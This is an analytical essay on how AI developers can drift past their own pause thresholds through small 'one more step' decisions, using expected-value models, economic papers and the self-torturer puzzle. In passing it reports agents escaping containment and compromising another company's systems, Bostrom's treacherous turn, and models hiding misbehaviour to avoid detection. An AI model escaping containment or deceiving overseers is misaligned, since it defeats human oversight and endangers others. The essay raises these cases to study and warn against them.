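# One more step: how small increases in risk erode preset thresholds for pausing AI development

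## What is a pause threshold, and what is the argument for one more step?

A pause threshold is a condition that an AI developer sets in advance. Once a model meets it, the developer is supposed to stop development or release until stated safeguards exist. Developers began publishing such thresholds in 2023. The thresholds come under pressure because models arrive in a series, and each is usually only somewhat more capable than the one before. A developer at its threshold can point out that the next model is barely riskier than the last, which it accepted. By following this one-more-step argument, a company can go well past the point at which it promised to stop, or end up moving that point. This gradual movement through small decisions is called drift.

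### Models, frameworks and tripwires

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and, increasingly, take actions on a computer. They gain their abilities through training rather than having them programmed line by line. In the simplified account in Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a system attempts a task more or less at random, receives a signal about how well it did, adjusts itself and tries again. After enough attempts it is good at the task, but its makers know very little about how it does it. They test it to find out what it can do, then release it, usually as a service and sometimes by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to run.

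The next generation of models is larger and uses more computing power and data. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, warn that new abilities, some of them dangerous, can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as models grow, though they note that one paper doubts this. Each further training run, or further deployment of a more capable model, is one step. Training counts as a step because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's production systems, according to an OpenAI report cited by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

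A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards they require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release.

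The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. As Karnofsky (2024) describes it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if need be the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Capability X is the tripwire. Karnofsky reserves these commitments for safeguards that are costly or slow to build, such as security strong enough to stop determined thieves from stealing a model's weights, since a developer can adopt a cheap safeguard straight away. A pause threshold therefore binds when complying is most burdensome, which is also when the developer will be receptive to reasons to carry on.

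One real example is version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which METR quotes. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" in creating known threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model at the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

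That condition does not specify a probability of disaster, which is typical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies define their limits by what models can do and do not seem to use thresholds for risk itself. Because these limits use capability as a proxy for risk, a developer can concede that a model has the specified capability and still argue that the danger has hardly grown.

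Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave open how to balance these two aims.

### The argument, and a company that uses it

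Some definitions first. The step risk of the nth step, pₙ, is the probability that this step causes the catastrophe in question, given that none has happened yet. The risk increment is the difference between this step's risk and that of the step before, pₙ − pₙ₋₁. The cumulative risk of a series is the probability that at least one of its steps causes the catastrophe, which for n steps is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The one-more-step argument then runs:

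1. The developer accepted the previous step, and was right to accept it.
2. The next step has a step risk only slightly higher than the previous one.
3. The next step promises benefits at least as large.
4. If the benefits have not shrunk, a slight increase in risk cannot turn an acceptable step into an unacceptable one.
5. Therefore the developer may take the next step.

Ostrey is an invented company. Before it trained any models, its board resolved to withhold any that could lead a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until the company had safeguards that outside testers could not break. Its risk team estimated the first model's step risk at 0.1%, and the estimate has risen by 0.1 percentage points with each model since. Ostrey released the ninth at 0.9%. The tenth is at 1%, and in tests it gets novices through most of the stages, though not reliably. The head of product tells the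 board that the company released the last model, that this one is 0.1 percentage points riskier, and that customers will find it more useful.

Everything she says is true. But the tenth model is also ten times as risky as the first, and a board asked to accept a 1% risk on day one might well have refused. Before the first release, the cumulative risk of the ten models was about 5.4%. If Ostrey continues to a twentieth model at the same pace, the next ten will carry a cumulative risk of about 14.5%, even though the increase in risk from one model to the next will never be larger than the one she has just asked the board to disregard.

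Her argument doesn't depend on the number ten. It would apply equally to the fifteenth model or the fiftieth, so Ostrey can pass its threshold without anyone having argued that the threshold was wrong. The argument relies on the claim that a slight increase in risk cannot make the difference. This is the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Applied often enough, the claim would justify any level of risk, so it cannot be true in general.

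The board could still be right to accept a 1% risk for the tenth model. That depends on what the model brings, and the size of the increment doesn't settle it. Small steps also have advantages. If the tenth model differs little from the ninth, the precautions that worked on the ninth will probably work again, and a flaw may well show up while engineers can still fix it. A company that jumped from its first model to its twentieth would learn less.

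A harder problem for Ostrey is that "slightly riskier" is an estimate, and *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, gives a reason to distrust it. If someone stole a model's weights and the weights spread widely, it would be hard to rule out that later enhancements would make the model more dangerous than it was at first. The essay concludes that training models even slightly bigger than the current best seems to add nontrivial risk. On this view, the risk of one more step includes whatever anyone may eventually do with the model, and Ostrey's release-day tests can measure only part of that.

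### Who has stated it

An early version appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team sees a much more general system behave well in a sealed test environment and lets it out, with fatal results. The researchers think the next step is safer than the last, not slightly riskier, and the few people who still warn of disaster have little influence because earlier alarms proved false. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse without warning if a system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, which he calls the treacherous turn.

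Cold Takes gives an example closer to a company meeting. One speaker wants to build a model ten times as big as the best existing one, and another fears disaster. The first has a chart showing that concerning incidents fall sharply as models grow more powerful, and projects that a big enough model should have essentially none. The second replies that the systems may have become better at not getting caught. The first speaker also wants to move quickly because competitors may reach the market sooner.

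Both stories involve a machine that hides what it is doing, but the argument doesn't require one. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected that without effective regulation AI would advance through "a gradual, messy series of innovations and incremental improvements" that blur the boundary of narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. If he is right, no single step will stand out as the one to refuse. Barkett and colleagues focus on how organisations behave. They argue that each generation a company deploys without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next, until the company no longer has to prove safety and the people urging caution have to prove danger instead. They take the pattern from research on past industrial accidents, where sincere and competent people came to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing had gone wrong. They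 acknowledge that intact organisations withhold the records needed to study this process, so their case about AI companies rests largely on analogy and on outside signs, such as the public departures of safety researchers.

All four describe the reasoning in order to warn against it. A developer who relied on it would presumably argue it better and say more about the next model's benefits.

### Three ways past a threshold

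If the commitment works, Ostrey either has its safeguards ready when a model meets the condition or stops until they are ready. It can also continue without the safeguards in three ways, which outsiders often confuse. The board can cross the threshold and ignore it, by releasing the tenth model despite agreeing that it meets the condition and that the safeguards are missing. It can judge that the threshold has not been reached, by deciding that "most of the stages, though not reliably" falls short of leading a novice through. Or it can rewrite the threshold, perhaps by adding that the novice must succeed with no other source of help.

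If a developer ignores a threshold, anyone with the test results and the text of the framework can show that it broke a promise. A finding that a model has not yet reached the threshold is harder to check because it depends on the tests. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that companies' tests were much easier than the tasks they stood for. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through every stage of a harmless project as hard as making a biological weapon. If a model did well on that, he argued, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

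Rewriting is the most ambiguous of the three. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and it would be strange to freeze thresholds that their drafters offered as early guesses. When a threshold changes, and in which direction, matters more than whether it changes. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt suspected that when a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic's label for one tier of safeguards, the company's security measures met a newly lowered standard but would have failed the old one. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied throughout. A company can also remove a category before setting a threshold for it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic had deferred a threshold for cyberattacks in one version of its framework and dropped the category in the February 2026 version, while continuing to test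 for the ability.

Small decisions can lead to any of these outcomes in four main ways. One is comparing each step only with the last, as Ostrey's head of product did. A fixed baseline guards against this, and some thresholds have one. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as using a world without generative AI.

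Developers may also take one more step because the absence of disaster so far reassures them. Barkett and colleagues argue that developers should treat earlier successful deployments as precedent rather than proof, and demand new evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

A developer can also compare its model's risk with that of other developers' models. The risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline is usually called marginal risk, and Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the concept to make its risk assessment depend partly on what other actors do. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, the developer's own model appears to add little risk, and the rival can reason the same way about its next model.

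The last route is vague wording. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about the meaning of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in the first version of OpenAI's framework. The second version uses "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and sets the tools of 2021 as the baseline for comparison, but readers must still decide how much help is meaningful.

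## When is one more step a mistake?

Whether a step is worth taking depends on its own risk and gain. These are simplest to weigh for someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they want the highest average outcome and don't mind how widely outcomes vary. Such a person can decide using a single inequality, which doesn't include the rise in risk since the previous step.

### The expected-value test

Let V be the present value of everything that would survive if the decision-maker stopped now, with later benefits discounted to today's terms. A step that goes well adds a gain g. A step that goes badly destroys everything, V and g alike. With a step risk of p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)(V + g), so the decision-maker should take the step if

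(1 − p)(V + g) > V.

Rearranging gives p < g/(V + g). The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest step risk worth accepting for that gain. With V = 100 and g = 2, it is 1.96%.

Suppose every step has a 1% risk. The first step has an expected value of 0.99 × 102 = 100.98, which is more than 100. Each success adds 2 to V, so the decision-maker has more to lose next time and the break-even risk falls. It reaches 1% when V is 198, after 49 steps. At that point another step makes no difference on average (0.99 × 200 = 198), and every step after that one lowers the expected value.

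The cumulative risk of those 49 steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39%. Before the first step, the whole plan has an expected value of 198 × 0.61, or about 121. A risk-neutral person who starts with 100 should therefore accept the plan despite its 39% chance of losing everything.

That may be a reason to doubt risk neutrality, but it is not a reason to refuse the 49th step. By then the company has run an enormous risk, but it has survived 48 steps, and stopping would not undo the danger it was in. That risk is sunk, like money already spent, and the company now has to decide only whether to accept another 1%. High cumulative risk alone therefore doesn't refute the one-more-step argument. It matters when someone is choosing a whole series of steps in advance, or when most of the risk comes from steps not yet taken.

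Mathematicians know this case as the burglar problem. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on the theory of when to stop, describes a burglar who gains µ on average from each burglary, has probability β of getting away each time, and loses everything if caught. He should retire once his takings reach βµ/(1 − β), regardless of how many burglaries he has got away with. For β = 0.99 and µ = 2, that threshold is again 198.

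The inequality covers only the next step, and the chapter also proves when that is enough. Roughly, stopping is the best policy if the next step isn't worth taking and no later step would be either, whatever happened in between. This condition holds in the burglar's case because his fortune only grows and his risk never falls. In other cases, looking only one step ahead can make someone stop too early. If stopping now yields 1, stopping after one step yields 0 and stopping after two yields 2, a person who considers only the next step will stop now and get 1. A developer might be in this position if a dangerous model would make its successors much safer, for example by speeding up safety research. That would be a proper argument for taking a step that fails the test, but the developer would have to identify the particular later steps and what they would bring.

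### When the risk climbs

The step risk now starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each step, while V still starts at 100 and each success still adds 2. Each expected value below is for the whole series up to and including that step, calculated before the first step.

| Step | Rise in risk | Step risk | Break-even risk | Cumulative risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
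| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.2% | 1.96% | 0.2% | 101.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 points | 1.6% | 1.72% | 7.0% | 107.9 |
| 9 | 0.2 points | 1.8% | 1.69% | 8.7% | 107.8 |
| 17 | 0.2 points | 3.4% | 1.49% | 26.6% | 98.3 |
| 25 | 0.2 points | 5.0% | 1.33% | 48.4% | 77.4 |

The decision-maker should stop after eight steps. The ninth is a small mistake because it reduces a certain value of 116 to an expected 115.9. By the 17th step, the whole series has a lower expected value than never starting. The 25th step alone reduces a certain 148 to an expected 142.5, in pursuit of a gain of 2.

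The central mistake in the one-more-step argument is to consider only the increase in risk at each step. That increase is 0.2 percentage points on every row, so it gives no more reason to stop at the 25th step than at the second. But a company that takes the 25th step runs a total risk of 5%.

The argument's fourth premise is that a slight increase in risk cannot turn a worthwhile step into a mistake as long as the benefits don't shrink. This premise fails between the eighth step and the ninth. It fails even when the risk doesn't increase at all. In the constant-risk case, the 51st step has the same risk and the same gain as the first, but it is a mistake because the company by then has twice as much to lose.

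A person who uses the argument can still reach the right answer. Suppose Ostrey, the invented company whose step risk rises by 0.1 percentage points per model, has the same starting value and gains. Its tenth model has a step risk of 1%, below the break-even risk of 1.67%, so on expected value alone the board should release it, as the head of product wants. The 16th model is the first to fail this test, with a step risk of 1.6% against a break-even risk of 1.52%, but her argument would support releasing it too.

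Comparing each step with the last also becomes more permissive as the steps get smaller. Ostrey could divide one large release into nine minor ones and present each as almost indistinguishable from the one before. Dividing the release barely changes the result of the expected-value test, because each smaller release brings only a fraction of the gain. If the ninth step in the table were split into nine steps, each with a 0.2% risk and a gain of 0.22, the first would still fail because its break-even risk is 0.19%.

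Assuming a steady rise of 0.2 points may also be too optimistic. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period that runs from AI able to automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, and three quarters of the danger, measured as accumulated hazard, falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard starts at about 0.5% and ends at a rate that would mean roughly a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Anyone who projected the early increments forward would badly underestimate the later ones. Gan took the scenario's main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and warns that they are not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give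 medians of 5 to 10%. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, but a possible one, and a developer in the first year could not rule it out just because the increments had been small so far.

### Wrong inputs and steps that bind

So far we have assumed that the developer knows p exactly, but even a modest error in p can make a plan much worse. Suppose the developer believes that every step carries a 1% risk, when the real figure is 2%. The break-even risk at the outset is 1.96%, so even the first step is a slight mistake. If the developer carries out its plan of 49 steps, the cumulative risk is about 63% instead of 39%, and the expected value of the plan is about 74 instead of 121. An error of one percentage point is enough to make a bad plan look good, and probably no one can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

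Harm that appears late complicates the idea of sunk risk. A company has survived a step only when that step can no longer hurt it, and a model released last year may still do damage next year. This remaining risk doesn't affect the next decision if nothing can be done about it, because it reduces the expected value of stopping and continuing in the same proportion. But a company that stops can often find problems and repair them. Suppose earlier steps carry a 2% chance of a disaster that has yet to surface, and a pause would halve it. With V at 100 and a gain of 2, a new step at 1% risk has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.99 × 102, or 98.96, while pausing is worth 99. The step is therefore a mistake by a narrow margin, although it would be worth taking if the earlier steps could no longer cause harm.

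One more step can also be a mistake if it makes stopping later harder. A release, for example, may bring customers who build on the product and investors who expect a successor. The test assumes that the decision-maker can take one step and reconsider before the next. In the rising-risk case, the eighth step is worth taking by itself. But if taking it committed the company to the ninth and tenth as well, the expected value of going ahead would be 113.6, less than the 114 it already had, so the company should stop after the seventh.

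### How much ruin is a richer world worth?

Risk neutrality is the assumption most favorable to continuing. Most people value a second million less than the first, which makes them risk-averse. Suppose the decision-maker values an outcome by its square root, so that having four times as much is only twice as good. In the constant-risk case, taking the first step is then worth 0.99 × √102, or about 9.9985, while standing still is worth √100, or 10, so this decision-maker would never begin.

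Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out what this means for economic growth and human extinction. In his first model, society chooses how many years T to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones treats the growth and the danger as arriving at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Society should keep running the AI as long as

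v(c) < g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American he puts this at about 6, since a year of life is worth some $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and at some point they have too much to lose. It is the burglar's rule again, with lives in place of loot.

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, v(c) rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of one in three. If it is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.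 If it is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

When Jones doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the best choice in his model is not to run the AI at all, whichever of the three coefficients he uses. He says both risk figures are "completely made up", but the model shows how sensitive the answer is to them. People who agree about every fact except whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% may disagree about whether to run the AI for four decades or shut it down today.

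In his second model, society takes the gamble only once. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but may cause immediate extinction, and Jones computes the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. It is 35% with a coefficient just above 1, 4.9% with 2 and 1.9% with 3. Even if AI brought infinite consumption overnight, a society with a coefficient of 2 should accept no more than 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at that coefficient would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because people would be risking their lives for longer lives as well as for more consumption.

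Whether counting future generations calls for more caution depends on what AI would do for them. They would lose everything in an extinction, so if V left them out and the gain stays the same, including them lowers the acceptable risk. Raising V from 100 to 1,000 with g still at 2 brings the break-even risk just below 0.2%, so even the first step in the rising series fails. But future people may share in the gain too. In Jones's first model, population and the discount rate cancel out, because everyone who would lose from extinction would also benefit from growth. In the second, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because so many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

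Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many readers will reject this assumption. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse would set lower limits on risk throughout.

### The value of waiting

The test compares stepping now with stopping for good, but it is often better to wait and learn more before deciding. The company loses that option if it steps now. Take V = 100 and g = 2 again, and suppose the step is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 3% risk. The average risk is 1.5%, which is below the break-even level, and stepping now has an expected value of 100.47. If a period of testing could reveal the true risk, the company would go ahead only if the step was safe, and the expected value would be 101. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.53, over a quarter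 of what the step would gain, to find out first.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a whole economy around this idea. Each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it has become by then, the greater the damage. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. A planner should switch sector i to the new technology once

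αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that there will be a disaster, λ is how fast one would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket contains the old technology's output that the sector would forgo and the damage the sector would suffer beyond what the new technology produced. ρ is the discount rate, g_N and g_O are the growth rates, and δᵢ measures damage here, although it was the extinction risk in Jones's notation.

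The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and the chance to learn. With an initial disaster probability of 20%, a 50% chance of being unable to switch back and damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The faster technology should spread more slowly because its damages would also grow faster. At their discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Delay loses little by comparison, because most of the benefits are also in the distant future. Where damages are small relative to output, they find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

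The disaster in their model is a costly misuse of technology that the economy survives, so the 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for avoiding extinction. The assumption easiest to challenge is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If developers discover an AI model's flaws mainly by releasing it, they learn less by waiting, and a limited release might be worth the risk as an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that early adoption could instead make a disaster more likely.

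They also show why a company can pass its own test and still adopt too soon. A firm that bears only part of the damage weighs the full gain against part of the loss, so it adopts earlier than the planner would. The problem may remain even when the firm's owners would die with everyone else. According to the forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

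Waiting is most valuable when the time is used to reduce risk. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be reduced further, and only then make his calculation. In Gan's scenario, a developer first spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has more computers, so the original path takes a smaller share of them and the rest stay on safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses nobody has measured.

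Waiting can also be risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. Otherwise, progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner or by making society rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. In the test, this means V is no longer secure. If stopping before the ninth step in the table carried a 0.5% chance of ruin that the step would remove, stopping would be worth 115.4 and stepping 115.9, so the step would be right. This result depends on the step removing the existing danger, and a more capable model could equally leave that danger in place and add its own.

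Bostrom (2026) goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something if nothing changes, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In an online version of the paper, he says that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk as such, and that it would have to count in any overall verdict. Even on this narrower basis, he recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment for many settings of the model, according to the abstract printed in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A patient deciding on such an operation would need to know the chance of dying in surgery and the chance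 of dying without it, and could not learn either from being told that the operation is only slightly more dangerous than the last one they survived.

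## Can someone who judges each step correctly still go too far?

The expected-value test works for someone who can put every outcome on one scale. If stopping is worth 116 and taking the next step is worth 115.9, they stop. They can go too far only by getting the numbers wrong. But a well-known puzzle suggests that people with ordinary wants may have no such scale. They could compare each step correctly with the alternative and still end up somewhere they would give something up to leave.

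### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he cannot feel the difference between them. White (2015) quotes the terms in full in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. At the start of each week the man may try out and compare settings, and the dial then returns to where it was. He can then either stay there or move up one setting and receive $10,000. Once he moves up, he can never turn the dial back down.

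The offer looks excellent every week, because moving up one setting feels no different and earns him $10,000, whether he goes from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 301. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and at 1,000 he faces a life of constant pain. By then he has $10 million and would return all of it to have the device switched off. He could have learned this from his first week's trial, so ignorance does not explain his mistake.

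The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. His preferences break this rule, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. Whichever one he stops at, he would rather be at another. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) notes that if he could go back, he would pay all his winnings to return to 0 and then be ready to start again.

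The puzzle resembles the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, reports wide agreement that removing one grain must at some point turn a heap into a non-heap, implausible as that sounds. Philosophers disagree about whether the boundary is unknowable or our use of the word "heap" has never settled one. Treating the self-torturer the same way would mean saying that in some week his comparison is wrong, even though he feels no worse and is $10,000 richer.

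### Is one of the turns a bad bargain?

The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) argues from simple averaging that if a hundred turns together do more harm than the money is worth, at least one of them must do more harm than the money for that turn is worth. For example, if a man would give more than $10 million to escape setting 1,000, the turns that took him there did an average of more than $10,000 worth of harm each.

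Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that a turn he doesn't feel could still leave him in more pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe the argument this way. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and the next setting 96% and 4%. He should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, even though he could never tell by comparing the two directly.

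Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, whatever words he would use at other times. They add that the puzzle remains even if he can barely feel each turn, since a large payment still seems worth a very slight ache. They also describe a case closer to AI, in which each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every choice is then identical, so under the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should either never start or never stop. They think someone could reasonably smoke a few and quit.

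Perhaps so, but expected value gives no reason to judge the series differently from its parts. Suppose each cigarette gives 1 unit of pleasure and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disease that does 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5, so each cigarette is worth smoking. Someone who plans to smoke 100,000 of them has a 63% chance of the disease and an expected harm of about 31,600. Even if the disease ends the smoking, the expected pleasure is about 63,200, so the whole plan is worthwhile too. A smoker who rejects the plan must put the harm of the disease above 100,000, and in that case the first cigarette wasn't worth smoking either. The choice is also between never and always only if the stakes stay the same. The burglar in the last section had a stopping point because he had more to lose after each success.

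Elson accepts that some turn of the dial is a bad bargain and explains why nobody can say which. He leaves aside undetectable differences and assumes that each setting hurts slightly more than the one before. In his model, the money is worth 5 units per setting, while the harm from the pain grows by about a third each time. The self-torturer does best at setting 10, where he is about 32 units ahead. By setting 16, he is worse off than if he had never begun.

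Because real preferences are not so exact, Elson replaces the single best setting with a zone of settings, each of which might be the best. The self-torturer should pick a setting in that zone and stop there, since stopping before the zone is clearly too early and stopping after it is clearly too late. Within the zone, each further turn looks harmless for the same reason that removing one more grain from a heap does. Elson admits that this does not solve Quinn's original version. If a turn makes no difference to how the man feels, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000.

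### Plans and permissions

Quinn's own solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White quotes him as writing that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". The self-torturer may change his plan only if he learns something new. If he planned to stop at 300, he has no reason to continue when he finds that 301 feels the same, because he knew it would when he made the plan.

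Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be irrational about planning to stop at setting 25 but stopping at 26, if the extra step brings more money and no noticeable increase in pain. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that someone who abandons one stopping point has little reason to expect to keep to the next, and so should expect to regret abandoning the first. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person knows the last setting is unacceptable and can count on stopping before it. They may be right about ideally rational people. For a company, whether one revision leads to another is a question of fact, and if the company has already moved its threshold several times, Bratman's prediction looks better than theirs.

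White finds a gap in all solutions of this kind. A man who never made a plan can go all the way to 1,000 without breaking one, but he has surely gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. By that standard, an AI developer that never published a pause threshold is no freer to continue than one that did.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the trouble comes from what they call vague projects, such as writing a good book. No particular afternoon's work is necessary for the book, and on many afternoons the writer would rather read the newspaper. But a writer who always reads the newspaper will never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even when none of the choices in it is. The self-torturer has the vague project of living without much pain. He must therefore stop in time, and at some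 point along the way he is permitted to turn down the money, even though taking it would be better considering that week alone. If the offer came only once, he should accept it.

This describes the self-torturer's situation well, but it would be little help to a board deciding on a release. At every meeting, the head of product could truthfully say that this release isn't the one that makes the whole series irrational. The board would be allowed to refuse that release but not required to. It might recognise the bad pattern only once it was complete, which would be too late if a catastrophe had already happened.

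The puzzle also applies to groups. In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), Chrisoula Andreou argues that a group could ruin its environment even without the conflicts of interest usually blamed for pollution, in which each polluter gains and others are harmed. Every month, the group could correctly say that another month of luxuries would make no significant difference to anyone's health. If she is right, competition is not the only possible cause of drift in AI, and a developer with no rivals could still reason its way past its threshold.

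Elson applied the puzzle to climate targets in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). He says he would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. A target such as 2°C of warming is somewhat arbitrary in the same way, but he thinks we should keep to it once we have agreed on it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer shouldn't move its threshold on the grounds that the original figure could have been slightly higher.

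### When the plan loses its appeal

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same throughout, but other people abandon a plan because their preferences change as the moment to act approaches. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was best when made but the planner no longer prefers to carry it out when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Impatience can have this effect. Suppose Ostrey, our invented company, can release a model on a certain date for a gain of 60, or finish its safeguards and release it three months later for a gain of 100. Its managers value a future gain by dividing it by one plus the number of months until it arrives. Nine months before the first date, the early release is worth 60/10, or 6, and the later one 100/13, or about 7.7, so they plan to wait. When the first date arrives, the early release is worth 60 and the later one only 100/4,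 or 25. The managers start to prefer the early release three and a half months before its date, without learning anything new.

This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. A manager who instead discounted by a steady 10% for each month of delay would value the later release at 72.9 on the first date, against 60 for the early one. The ratio between the two values would be the same at every earlier date, so that manager would never switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites research by George Ainslie and others suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences as a smaller reward gets close. Some people guard against this with personal rules or penalties. The research concerns individuals, and a company's board might be more or less patient than its members.

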